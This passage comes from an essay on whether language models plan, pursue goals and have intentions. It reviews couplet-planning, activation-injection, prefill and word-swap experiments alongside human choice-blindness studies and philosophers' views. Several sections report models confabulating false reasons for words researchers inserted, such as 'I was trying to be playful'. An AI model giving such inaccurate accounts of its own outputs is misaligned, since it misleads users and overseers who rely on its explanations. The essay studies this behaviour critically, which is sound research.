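So the experiments are consistent with the view that a language model is a predictor, but they refute the idea that a predictor considers only the next word. They also count against the claim in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" that models stitch text together "haphazardly". The reply also explains why models plan in some cases but not others. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that networks learn to plan where it improves their predictions enough to be worthwhile. Models have to choose between "a" and "an" far more often than they have to write rhyming couplets, which would explain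 why the Qwen models managed the first and struggled with the second.

They also note that pretraining puts limited pressure on a network to plan. If it fails to anticipate "accountant" and predicts "a", the training text still supplies "an" for its next prediction. A model trained with rewards for its own complete answers has to continue from the words it wrote, including the wrong ones. Post-trained models did score higher on most of Maar and colleagues' planning measures. Nainani and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma-2-2B also planned in code, but less successfully, so post-training seems to have improved an existing ability.

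Where planning comes from doesn't decide whether it amounts to intending, since none of the philosophers' accounts requires an intention to have a particular origin. The difficulty for the other side is that a forecast of the ending and an aim at the ending have so far produced the same results. They should differ when something goes wrong. Suppose the random draw picks "a" after "His hunger was", and that "a" is the next word in 5% of lines ending in "rabbit" and 50% of those ending in "habit". A forecaster should revise its expectation of "rabbit" from 0.7 to 0.19:

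(0.7 × 0.05) ÷ (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.19

A poet determined to end on "rabbit" would look for another way to reach it, perhaps "His hunger was a match for any rabbit". The contrast isn't perfect, because a poet may also switch to "habit" when it becomes easier. But if a model kept returning to one word when the text made other endings more likely, the forecast explanation would be hard to defend.

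One result from Hanna and Ameisen comes close to this test. They steered a model towards a different rhyme while it wrote each line, then removed the last word and let the model finish without steering. It returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. But a forecaster would do the same, since couplets normally rhyme and the model had only one word left to write.

### What planning shows about intention

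Planning meets the five tests for an intention best in the Claude models. These models represent the word that will end a line several words before writing it. That representation shapes the words in between and helps cause the ending. When researchers change it, the new line usually makes sense.

It is much less clear whether the plan persists or whether the model corrects for disturbances to it. In the carrot couplet, the planning features were active only on the line break. The model used them from there when writing later words, but the experiment didn't show it restoring the plan if it was disturbed. The couplet experiments also didn't test self-report, because no model was asked which word it was going to write.

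The feature for "green" is active wherever the word occurs, even when it is misspelt, and Hanna and Ameisen found that their planning features also simply represent the word. These features don't represent that the model will write it. They are part of a plan because of where they are active and what they do there. That is enough for Bratman, who defines intentions by their role, but a defender of the belief view would want evidence that the network represents the word as one it is going to write.

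The carrot couplet, the best-known example of a model planning a word, also reverses the original argument for intentions. It contains no departures from the model's top choices, because Lindsey and colleagues had the model take its most likely token at every step. We should expect this, since a plan for "rabbit" makes "like" more likely, and few other endings work well after "like a starving". The planned word should therefore have a low surprisal when the model reaches it.

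Planning can still make a model likely to write words that are rare in English or that most writers wouldn't choose. Hanna and Ameisen's interventions made a difference mainly where the right article was "an", which is much rarer than "a". The plan for "accountant" made "an" the more likely article. Similarly, a model that planned an image of injury could give "wound" a high probability where most writers would put "lantern".

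### Aims that outlast a line

A rhyme is a very small goal, and an agent working on a task needs one that lasts for many steps. A common measure of goal-directedness is how well a goal predicts behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) quotes a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, in which a choice is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict the choice by assuming it "is optimizing" that goal. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse in a maze. If the mouse turns towards the cheese wherever the cheese is, we can predict its turns by assuming it wants the cheese. This is close to a quantitative version of Dennett's intentional stance.

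*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the grid-world study with the locked doors and keys, applied this approach to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The researchers compared its moves with the best possible ones on grids of different sizes and with different numbers of obstacles. Its performance depended on how difficult a grid was, and changed little when a grid was altered without becoming harder or easier. Such alterations would probably have had a larger effect on a model that had only memorised familiar layouts.

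The useless key influenced the model's route, so "reach the goal, and favour keys" predicts its moves better than "reach the goal" does. But with enough such additions, an observer could fit a goal to almost anything, which is a weakness of judging by behaviour alone. The researchers therefore argue that behavioural tests need to be combined with an examination of the network's internals.

They found internal states consistent with pursuing a goal. As the model reasoned, the information in its activations shifted from the general layout of the grid towards what it needed for its next move. But they read these states with probes, which, as with the couplets, don't show whether the model uses the information. To test that, researchers would have to change the represented position of the goal and see whether the model headed for the new position, fetching a key on the way if a door was locked.

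## Can a model tell the words it meant from words inserted into its answer?

The last of the five tests for an intention is whether a system can report its aim without inferring it from its own output. The couplet experiments did not cover this test. Asking a model afterwards whether it meant a word proves little, since anyone who reads the finished line can give a sensible reply. Several researchers have therefore inserted words into a model's answer, so that they know the model did not choose them. Some also alter the model's activations to find out what its reply depends on.

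### The bread experiment

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) ran the best-known experiment of this kind on nine Claude models. The user shows the model a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and asks which word comes to mind. Lindsey prefills the answer with a random word, such as "bread", so that the model seems to have written it. The user then asks whether the model meant to say that or it was an accident. The models usually answer, correctly, that it was an accident.

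A model could arrive at this answer in two ways. It could reread the sentence and judge whether "bread" is a likely response to it. Or it could use what it had computed before the word appeared, which would be a little closer to Anscombe's knowledge without observation. The second way is possible because a network stores some results of its calculations on each token and uses them when it processes later tokens. When the question comes, those stored results could still include information about the word the model was about to write.

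To find out, Lindsey altered the stored results. Lindsey first recorded the model's activations just before it answered the request "Tell me about bread", then subtracted its average activations for a hundred other words to get a representation of bread. Lindsey added this representation to the activations on the sentence about the clock, before the inserted word. With this injection, Claude Opus 4.1 more often answered that it had meant to say "bread", and it made up a reason why the word had come to mind. The model backed away from its invented reason in one published example, where the reason was too odd to sustain, but stuck to a plausible one in another.

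Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random pairs of sentence and word, at five injection strengths and in many layers. Another Claude model judged from the first 20 tokens of each reply whether the model denied having meant the word. Replies that first said the word was intended and then backed away from this were generously counted as claiming it.

The controls are the strongest part of the experiment. For each model, Lindsey measured the rate of disowning with no injection and with an unrelated word injected, then used the lower rate as the baseline. A general disturbance therefore can't explain the drop. Injecting "bread" after the inserted word, on the tokens of the question about it, had no similar effect, so timing mattered too. Lindsey also tested whether the model could still copy out the sentence, in case the injection had overwritten it.

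Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, changed their answers most, and many of the others also changed theirs, but less. In Opus 4.1, injection worked best just past the middle layer, while two other tests of introspection worked best about two thirds of the way through the layers. Lindsey infers that models have several narrow mechanisms for introspection instead of one general ability.

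Lindsey is cautious about the results. Models usually failed to introspect, each experiment used only one or a few prompt wordings, and such injections never occur in ordinary use. A representation of "bread" may also carry unintended meanings.

### Fit or cause?

Lindsey uses "intention" in a narrow sense in this experiment, to mean the network's stored prediction of its next word, and suggests that some component compares that prediction with the word that actually appears. Such a component would be useful for ordinary prediction, because how surprising the last few words were helps predict how predictable the next ones will be.

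If a model judges whether it meant a word by checking the word against a stored prediction, it should be readiest to own its most predictable words. That would be awkward for people who see choice in unlikely words. Suppose the random draw picks "wound" at a probability of 0.10, when the stored prediction favoured "lantern". "Wound" would fit that prediction poorly, so the model should be more inclined to disown "wound" than "lantern". This remains a guess, because Lindsey didn't ask about words that the models had sampled themselves.

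A check for fit can also get the cause wrong. After the injection, the network contained a state that favoured "bread", but the word was in the answer because Lindsey typed it. Davidson's churchgoer would make the same mistake if he wanted to please his mother but went only because a friend was singing, and then said he went to please her.

Another, more deflationary explanation is that the injection may have changed how the network read the sentence, since it changed the activations there. If the line about the clock now seems related to bread, "bread" is a reasonable response, and a model that worked everything out afresh would accept the word too. The copying test doesn't rule this out, because a network can use different information to copy a sentence than to say what the sentence brings to mind. The same problem came up with couplets, where steering at the word to be rhymed was hard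 to distinguish from changing the word. Lindsey accepts that a spectrum exists between rereading the raw text and consulting a finished prediction, and the experiment doesn't show exactly where the models fall on it.

### Critics and replications

Most of the criticism concerns a companion experiment, in which Lindsey told the models that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether they detected one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it reported no injected thought in 100 trials without an injection.

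*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) tried a yes-or-no version on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open model. After correcting for the model's usual bias towards "no", the strongest injections seemed to give 97.3% accuracy. But the apparent detection was a general drift towards "yes". The injections moved the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" by 3.19 on the detection question, and by 3.22 when the question was whether humans can breathe underwater.

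However, when Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the small model which one, it was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy. A drift towards answering "yes" cannot produce either result. Both abilities disappeared when the injection came in later layers, perhaps because too few layers remained to process it.

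*Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post about 14 open models, argues that injection mostly makes a model less sure of the answer it was going to give. It also explains how a check like Lindsey's, which found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions, could miss this effect. Suppose an injection raises the score of "yes" relative to "no" by 4. If the gap starts at −2, the chance of "yes" rises from 12% to 88%. If it starts at −10, as it might for a question about whether the Earth is flat, the chance rises from 0.005% to 0.25%, which is too small an increase to notice by counting answers.

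These criticisms weaken the bread experiment less. Any injected word should push a model towards "yes" or uncertainty, but Lindsey's models accepted "bread" more readily after an injection of "bread" than after one of something else. *Introspection or entropy?* itself acknowledges that some models use earlier internal states to judge whether a prefilled word was theirs.

The finding may not hold outside Claude. *emergent introspection does not replicate on llama 3 1 405b*, another forum post, describes a failed attempt to reproduce it in a very large open model. Its author tentatively suspects that the ability comes from Anthropic's post-training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also points to post-training, since it traces the detection of injected concepts to a circuit that the base model lacks.

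Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, repeated the bread test with a model that reads images and found no effect. They showed it a picture, prefilled its answer to a question about the main object, and asked whether it had intended that answer. The model accepted the right object in 97% of trials and rejected a wrong one in 99%. When they injected the concept of the wrong object beforehand, the model accepted that object in at most 1.3% of trials. This test is harder than Lindsey's because "pizza" is a wrong answer to a picture of a zebra whatever the model was about to write, while almost any word can come to mind when someone reads a sentence. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues think the model mainly compared the answer with the picture.

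### Longer insertions

A single random word is easy to recognize as inserted, but Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested more believable insertions in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They wrote 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. For each model, they kept the questions it answered the same way across seven rewordings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice, let the model continue, and afterwards asked it whether any of the earlier text was not its own.

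Claude Opus 4.5 spotted between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were placed, and never disowned its own text. The prompt evidently matters a great deal, since the model spotted 95% of the insertions into its reasoning when prompted most explicitly.

The experiment also bears on whether a model corrects its course when someone disturbs the text, which the couplet studies left open. In one example, the inserted text praises blockbusters at length, and the model then writes that it prefers indie games. When the insertion was in its reasoning, Opus 4.5 went back to its usual answer 48.6% of the time. A system with a goal should do this, but it is weaker evidence of a goal than it seems, because the question about games is still in the text. A model with a stable leaning would reach its usual answer by considering the question again, without having kept any earlier aim.

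Whether a model returned to its usual answer had little to do with whether it noticed the insertion. Wang and colleagues prefilled the start of a direct answer from Opus 4.5. In 28% of trials, the model followed the inserted preference but afterwards said the text was not its own. In another 12%, it dropped the preference but still claimed the text. Whether a model disowned a passage depended mainly on the passage's style, a clue that an outsider who knew the model's style could also have used.

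Models were also bad at recognising their own work on longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing almost every programming transcript, including most of its own successful ones. GPT-5.2 was more likely to claim a transcript as its own if the task had succeeded. In some tests, Opus 4.5 revealed that it was relying on hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in the text.

### Text that a model treats as its own

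A network might respond differently to its own text even when its answers don't mention the difference. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for this difference in the entropy of the next-token distribution. They report that entropy is three to four times lower when a post-trained model continues its own text than when it continues other text. For Llama 3.1 70B, the median was 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web pages.

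Chat answers and web pages differ in much more than authorship. In a fairer comparison, five models answered the same 20 prompts, and then each read all the answers. Each model's entropy was lowest on its own answers. The gap was only 0.1 to 0.4 nats among the largest models and roughly zero among models with about two billion weights. The 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 showed no gap as a base model. Supervised fine-tuning produced one, but only for text in the assistant's part of the conversation. Later stages of post-training extended it to text in other positions.

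Surprise explains part of the effect. In their measurements, the entropy after a new token depended on how surprising that token was compared with what the model expected:

relative change in entropy ≈ a × (surprisal − entropy) ÷ entropy + b

The "entropy" on the right is the value before the token arrives, a is the model's sensitivity and b is a constant. After "The moon hung like a", the entropy was 1.28 nats. "Wound" has a surprisal of 2.30, so the fraction is 0.80, which pushes the next entropy up. "Lantern" has a surprisal of 0.92, so the fraction is −0.28, which pushes it down. The sensitivity was similar for base and post-trained models. The constant was close to zero for web text but strongly negative at the start of a chat answer, where the model became more certain even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. Asvin G. and Lindsey also found a representation of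 surprise in the activations, and when they steered the model towards higher surprise, its entropy rose.

For post-trained models, these measurements provide some of the evidence that the belief view of intention needs, because the network responds differently to text it has written and text it has only read. They do not show that the network represents the text as its own, since a familiar style might be enough to lower the entropy. Asvin G. and Lindsey leave open how the models distinguish the two kinds of text. Their title refers to the broader idea that post-training turns a simulator of characters into something that acts as a character.

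### A topic before the first word

In the same study, Asvin G. and Lindsey also tested whether a model commits to a whole topic. They gave Llama 3.1 70B eight open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 answers to each. For every request, the post-trained model's answers centred on far fewer topics than the base model's. They conclude that the model settles on a topic before its first token.

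The repetition alone doesn't establish this. It shows that the random draw seldom changes the topic, which is the narrowing that post-training usually brings, and a model could write about the same food every time by giving its name a high probability when the moment comes. Their next experiment is better evidence. They prefilled an opening such as "Haggis is" after either the open request or a request to describe haggis, and measured entropy over roughly the next 300 tokens. The post-trained model was less certain after the open request, where haggis was presumably not what it had been going to write about. In the base model the difference went the other way. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two conditions, but its abstract and its chart agree on this direction.)

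Finally, Asvin G. and Lindsey tested what the model's answer about prefilling depends on. They instructed it in advance to answer a question and then say whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer. The model chose a food freely and correctly reported no prefill. When they replaced the stored results on the tokens of the question with those from "Describe haggis", the model reported a prefill that had not happened. They could produce this error with all eight requests.

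The swap also worked in the other direction. When they prefilled text about haggis after the open request, the model gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 in the five subjects where it reliably flagged short insertions. The swap lowered that probability to below 0.01 in four of them and to 0.16 in the fifth. It worked even when they made it after the model had finished its answer, just before the verdict. So the model seems to judge authorship by comparing the answer with the stored results when it has to report, rather than as it writes.

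The stored results that Asvin G. and Lindsey swapped, which they call the model's stored intent, come from the question and presumably also record what it was. A person who remembers being asked about haggis and finds an answer about apples will suspect tampering without checking what they meant to say. The swap may have worked the same way, by changing the model's record of the question. This explanation fits the model's performance before the swap less well, because haggis is a good answer to a request for a food. To tell it from a food it had picked itself, the model needed some information about what it would have written, or at least about how it writes. A cleaner test would change the represented topic without changing the question.

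The model's representation of surprise played no part in the verdict. When Asvin G. and Lindsey applied only the part of the swap that lay along the model's representations of surprise and entropy, the verdict did not change, and applying the rest reproduced the whole effect. A network can therefore represent a word as unexpected without this affecting its report. *Latent Introspection* found something similar in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, whose answers denied that a concept had been injected even though its inner layers carried clear signs of the injection. When the prompt included accurate information about how such introspection might work, the model's sensitivity to injection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%.

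### "I was trying to be playful"

In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) altered answers while the models were still writing them, and did not ask the models about the changes. Whenever a model wrote "the", a program replaced it with an unrelated word such as "scarf", and the model continued from the altered text. Cetoli tested each of 100 simple factual questions with each of 100 household words and the phrase "Mandela effect", a term for a shared false memory, making 10,100 trials per model. The 19 open models had about 2 to 72 billion weights. None was a frontier model, and Cetoli ran some in compressed form.

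After a swap, average surprisal over the next eight tokens was higher than in an undisturbed answer for all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats. Three of the 19 models judged the replies by majority vote. Depending on the model, 62% to 97% of replies became incoherent or fixated on the odd word, and 1% to 46% included a remark that something was wrong. Fewer than 0.1% of all replies included a statement that one word had replaced another, and no model's rate exceeded 1.3%.

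The rise in surprisal isn't evidence of what the model meant to write, because text after a misplaced "scarf" is harder for any reader to predict, even one with no aims. The size of the rise also had little to do with how often a model remarked on the odd word. Gpt-oss-20B had the largest rise but remarked on the word in 13% of its replies, while Qwen2.5-14B did so in 46% with a rise of only 0.18 nats.

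Some replies included an explanation for the inserted word, usually a false one. Gemma 3 27B explained "scarf" in its answer by writing "I was trying to be playful". Qwen2.5-72B apologised for "Rowboat" and wrote that it had meant to say "That's all!" Another model wrote that the user had made a typing error. Psychologists call a false but sincere-sounding explanation a confabulation.

The 0.1% figure probably understates what such models could notice, because nobody had told them that tampering was possible. In the other experiments, the researchers asked about it directly.

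| Study | What the researchers inserted | Did they ask about it? | How often models noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | One random word as the whole answer | Yes | Usually |
| Wang and colleagues | An argument for the other preference | Yes | 9–35% for Claude Opus 4.5, more with explicit prompting |
| Asvin G. and Lindsey | An opening on a set topic | Yes, announced in advance | Reliably in five of eight subjects |
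| Cetoli | A random word for every "the" | No | 1–46% remarked on the word, under 0.1% named a swap |

The program also made it hard for a model to explain what had happened, because the program changed the explanation too. One model's attempt came out as "Lantern is replaced with lantern".

Some models recovered from an inserted word without explaining it. Gemma 4 31B was asked for the capital of Australia, and "canoe" was inserted at the start of its answer. The answer read "Canoeberra is canoeberra" before the model corrected it to Canberra. This is a very small example of the kind of recovery that the fourth test requires. As with the games, the question was still in the context, so the model could work out the right answer from it.

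A model can hold information about what it was going to write, use it to judge whether a word was its own, and still give a false reason for a word that someone else inserted. The evidence for each part comes from different models, and all three occur together only in Lindsey's bread experiment. There, Opus 4.1 used its altered activations to judge the word its own, then made up a reason for having thought of bread.

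### People do this too

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked. In another study, people who had memorised the word pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a brand of detergent. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that they liked the box. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, as an observer would.

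A 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues was more like the prefill experiments. They showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. People noticed the switch in at most about a quarter of the trials. In many of the other trials, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by praising a feature that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

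A later experiment did the same with speech. In 2014 Andreas Lind, Hall, Johansson and colleagues had people name the colour in which a word was printed while listening to themselves through headphones. Sometimes people said one colour but heard a recording of their own voice say another. When the timing was good, they missed about two thirds of these substitutions, and they took most of the unnoticed words to be their own. This suggests that speakers learn what they have said partly by listening to themselves.

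Lindsey's result about timing has a human parallel. Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley reported in 1999 that when someone else steered a shared cursor to an object, people felt more strongly that they had meant to stop there if they had heard the object's name shortly before. Hearing the name just afterwards did not have this effect.

The resemblance is weak evidence about how models work, because their training text is full of people excusing slips of the tongue and explaining failed jokes. A network that had learned only how such passages continue would also write "I was trying to be playful" after a misplaced "scarf". The human studies are more useful for deciding what we can conclude from a false explanation.

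### What a false reason counts against

In the experiment with photographs, people had chosen a face before the trick. Their false explanations afterwards did not undo that choice or make it unintentional, but they did lack accurate knowledge of what they had chosen and why. Likewise, an invented motive for "scarf" cannot show that a model has no intentions. If Claude 3.5 Haiku planned "rabbit" at the end of the first line, a silly explanation of the couplet afterwards would not change that plan. Davidson, Bratman and Dennett all define intention without requiring a correct report, so on their accounts the false motives are evidence only against self-knowledge.

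Anscombe and those who identify intention with a kind of belief hold that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. A model with this kind of knowledge should reject Anscombe's question "Why?" when it is asked about the inserted word "scarf". Gemma's reply instead gives a purpose for the word. On this view, the reply suggests that the model is poor at explaining itself and also that it lacked, or did not use, the knowledge that should distinguish its own words from inserted ones.

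Even so, a few failures don't show that models lack intentions, or the people who defended the wrong photograph would lack them too. Those people were deliberately deceived, and they usually know what they are doing. It would matter much more if models were wrong about their words in ordinary use, but these experiments mostly depend on tampering, so we can't learn from them how often that happens.

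False reasons do weaken one popular kind of evidence, a model's own explanation of its words. A user who admires the line about the moon may ask the chatbot why it wrote "wound", and it may answer that it wanted to disturb the reader. Suppose it would give an answer like that 90% of the time, whether such an aim had guided the line or the word had come from a lucky draw. Then the answer shouldn't change anyone's opinion about which happened. The invented motives suggest that models often give such answers after a lucky draw, but they give no reason to think that models rarely give them when an aim did guide the word.

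Asking before the word appears would be more informative. Researchers could stop a model at the line break of a couplet, copy its state, and ask the copy which word will end the next line, so that the answer doesn't influence the poem. They could then replace the representation of "rabbit" with that of "mouse" in both the original and the copy, and ask the copy again. If the copy changed its answer to "mouse", and the original went on to write a line ending in "mouse", the copy's answer would have been based on the same state that guided the line.

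## Do philosophers find intentions in language models, and whose would they be?

Philosophers have considered what language models do and what researchers have found inside them, and have drawn very different conclusions about intention. Some compare the states inside a network with human intentions, others judge only by behaviour, and some think a language model is the wrong kind of thing to intend anything. Many of these arguments also leave open whose intention it would be. When a chatbot writes a poem, the candidates include the network, the character it is playing, the assistant its developers trained, and the people whose words and judgements shaped it.

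### Five marks of an intention

Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, compares representations in language models with five features of human intentions, leaning heavily on Bratman's account. Williams explains them in an interview, AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*:

- An intention directs action, as the shopper's list does in Anscombe's example.
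- It can concern the distant future, such as retirement, as well as the next second.
- It can be abstract. People can intend to get a well-paid job without having a particular job in mind.
- It involves commitment, which means settling on one option and not reconsidering without a reason.
- It takes part in planning, in the ways that Bratman describes.

Williams applies these to two candidates, the "rabbit" feature from the carrot couplet and a function vector, which is a pattern of activations that represents a task. If a prompt lists opposites, such as "rich, poor, young, old, big, small", and ends with "up", a model will usually write "down". Eric Todd and colleagues found a function vector behind this ability. When they inserted it while a model was processing the single word "common", the model wrote "rare". The vector works for many words, so it represents a kind of action and leaves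 the particular word open, much as the job-seeker's intention leaves the job open.

Both candidates do fairly well on abstraction and on distance in time, although planning a line of verse looks much less far ahead than planning for retirement. The evidence for planning comes mainly from the couplet. Whether either candidate directs action depends on what gives a state its function. On one view, a state's function is what it causes, so both candidates direct action. Other philosophers hold that a heart's function is to pump blood because pumping is the reason hearts evolved. On this view, a network's training history matters. If a "rabbit" state arose in pretraining, when the network doesn't yet write anything, training kept it because it improved predictions, and making the network write "rabbit" is a side effect. Training by reward can favour a state because of what it makes the network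 write. So on this second view, a chatbot could have states whose function is to direct action even if its base model has none.

A chatbot processes a user's message before it starts writing its reply, so a "rabbit" feature that becomes active at that stage may be describing the message rather than directing the reply.

Both candidates do worst on commitment. "Rabbit" and "habit" were both active before the second line of the couplet, and Williams points out that both influenced what followed. An intention would have committed the model to one of them. Williams suspects that the problem is fundamental, because networks always have many features active at once, and influencing the output is good enough for the tasks they perform.

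Some of the indecision comes from the sampler, which can end the couplet differently on different runs. Always picking the most likely token would remove that variation, but it wouldn't show that the network had settled on a word in advance, since unevenly weighted scales also tip the same way every time. Williams calls the overall result mixed and doubts that the question has a clear yes-or-no answer.

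### Can looking inside settle the matter?

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think Williams may have been too quick to judge that the couplet falls short on commitment. People often pursue one plan while keeping another in reserve, and they choose their steps so that they can still switch. The influence of "habit" could be a reserve plan of this kind. They don't insist on this reading, but they argue that nobody can tell a reserve plan from a lack of commitment by examining the two features in isolation.

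The published couplet gives their suggestion little support. Once the model had written "His hunger was like a starving", the line could no longer sensibly end in "habit", so the model did not keep its supposed reserve plan open. The model did write a line ending in "habit" when researchers suppressed "rabbit", but we would also expect that if two tendencies were competing and the stronger one was removed.

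Their general objection is harder to answer. Suppose researchers find a direction in a network's activations that separates true statements from false ones. This may show what the network believes, or only what it accepts, in Bratman's sense of treating something as settled for the purpose of acting. A barrister may accept that a client is innocent during a trial without believing it. Philosophers distinguish the two by varying the practical stakes, which can change what people accept but shouldn't change what they believe. Researchers can't distinguish them with a probe trained on a list of true and false sentences. A feature for "wound" raises the same difficulty. It might represent the word the model is aiming at, the word this reader expects, or the word that gloomy poems tend to end on.

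Friedman and Duede compare the situation to research on weakly electric fish, which adjust their electric fields when they meet so as not to jam one another. Researchers mapped this response by applying signals to the whole body of the fish. They realised only after watching fish hunt that such signals come from other fish, while prey produce much narrower ones. When they tested narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism that the earlier work had missed. Friedman and Duede treat conversation as a language model's natural environment. They propose varying the model's training and standing instructions, the user's prompt, the tools the model can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see.

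Behaviour alone is weak evidence of intention, because a network trained on human writing can imitate almost any pattern of human conduct. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), therefore treat internal states and dispositions to act as separate requirements. They argue that language models meet five conditions that leading theories set for mental representation: the models' internal states carry information about the world, cause behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein are much more tentative about action. Intentions require outputs stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. The two philosophers find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but not decisive, so they leave open whether the models have intentions.

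Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, survey the debate and recommend combining behavioural tests on unfamiliar material with interventions that show which internal states cause the behaviour. They explain that well-informed people disagree sharply because some arguments rely on facts about a model before training, such as its design, data and objective, while others rely on what the trained network does. Which facts seem relevant depends on assumptions about meaning and mind that the participants often leave unstated. Friedman and Duede accept that work on internal mechanisms is useful, so the remaining dispute is mostly about whether evidence from behaviour or from mechanisms should come first.

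### Names that nobody had used before

Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), look for intentions in a model's words instead of its activations. They first defend the view that a language model is a cultural technology like a printing press, with no beliefs, desires or intentions. They argue that a model's sentences can get their meaning from people even when nobody has written those sentences before. If a stray page blows into a faulty photocopier, the word "Shakespeare" on the copy refers to the poet, although nobody meant to copy it. Each word in a new sentence similarly gets its meaning from its earlier uses. The combination is meaningful too, because the model would have produced gibberish if it had learned from gibberish.

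"The moon hung like a wound" is easy to explain in this way, because every word in it is old and an English reader can follow the comparison. By their argument, the line therefore isn't evidence of an intention, however fresh it seems.

It is harder to explain how a made-up name refers to someone. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and describe them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but no earlier text used it for him. According to a standard theory, a new name refers to a particular person or thing because someone intends to use it that way. If GPT-4 had that intention, it would fully explain the name's reference.

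They consider whether a person could have supplied the intention instead, and raise an objection to each possibility:

| Whose intention? | Objection |
|---|---|
| People who rated answers in training | Models without such training could probably invent names too |
| The developers | One team might build a model only to measure the probabilities of sentences, and another might build the same model as a chatbot, but the names would mean the same |
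| The user who wrote the prompt | A random process might happen to produce the same prompt |
| The reader | Readers can also make sense of marks that the wind leaves in sand, which mean nothing |

They regard the appeal to readers as the most promising option for those who deny that models have intentions. On more sophisticated versions, words mean whatever would give a reader the most knowledge, which rules out the wind. But suppose a species of frog evolved to croak something like "rain" on nights before wet weather. An English speaker could learn about the weather from the croak, but the croak still wouldn't be the English word.

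Lederman and Mahowald conclude only that invented names are some evidence of intentions. Their case is stronger if, as Dennett holds, a system has intentions when attributing them explains its behaviour well. One can also deny that the invented name "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone, and Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with that reply. The difficulty with it is that a reader who works out that the passage is about Robespierre seems to have understood the name correctly.

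### A single desire

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, also follows Dennett, and deliberately gives models the benefit of the doubt. Frankish asked ChatGPT 3.5 whether the novelist Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where his bride was, and where an admirer should go to see the town where he married. The answers all fitted a belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine. Someone who attributed that belief to the model could have predicted the gist of every answer, whereas someone who knew only that its makers had designed it to converse could not. (In another trial, it said he married in Paris.)

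Beliefs don't lead to action without desires, so Frankish asks what desires a language model has. Dennett's method is to attribute to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs. Frankish argues that informing, warning or comforting people would satisfy none of a language model's needs, so its only basic desire is to play what Frankish calls the chat game. The player receives text and has to answer cooperatively by human standards, meaning that the answer should be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Users can adjust the rules by asking for fiction or verse.

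On this account, a model asked for a strange poem writes "the moon hung like a wound" because it wants to play the game and believes the line is a good move. It doesn't want to disturb the reader. Frankish also allows that the goal of predicting the next word might describe a real pattern in the model's behaviour. But to predict anything from that goal, we would have to attribute to the model countless detailed beliefs about sequences of words, which is no easier than reasoning from how it was built.

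Frankish explains everything a model says by a single desire, to play the chat game. He thinks we need to attribute more desires to people, because their words are connected to a vast amount of other behaviour. That was a clear difference when chatbots only produced text, but models now also run programs, search the web and send emails. When an agent writes "I'll run the tests before changing anything" and then does so, its words and actions fit together in the way Frankish describes. Models' range of behaviour is still much narrower than a person's, but his reason for attributing only one desire to them is weaker than it was.

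Frankish could appeal to the argument about needs, but he credits a chess program, which has no needs either, with wanting to play chess. If a system without needs can want to play a game, it isn't obvious why it couldn't want to win a particular exchange or end a stanza on a particular image.

### The case against

In a 2022 paper, Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, warned about using words such as "knows" and "believes" for language models. He argued that when we ask a bare language model who first walked on the Moon, we are really asking which words are likely to come next, given how people write. Many readers took this to mean that a model is nothing more than its statistics. Shanahan rejected that reading in a 2024 note, explaining that the paper was about the misuse of words and did not offer a theory of what models are.

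*LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) argues that language models have no artistic intention of their own because they sample from a next-token distribution. It adds that they have no inner life, and that giving an artificial agent a written inner monologue doesn't change this, because a language model writes the monologue too.

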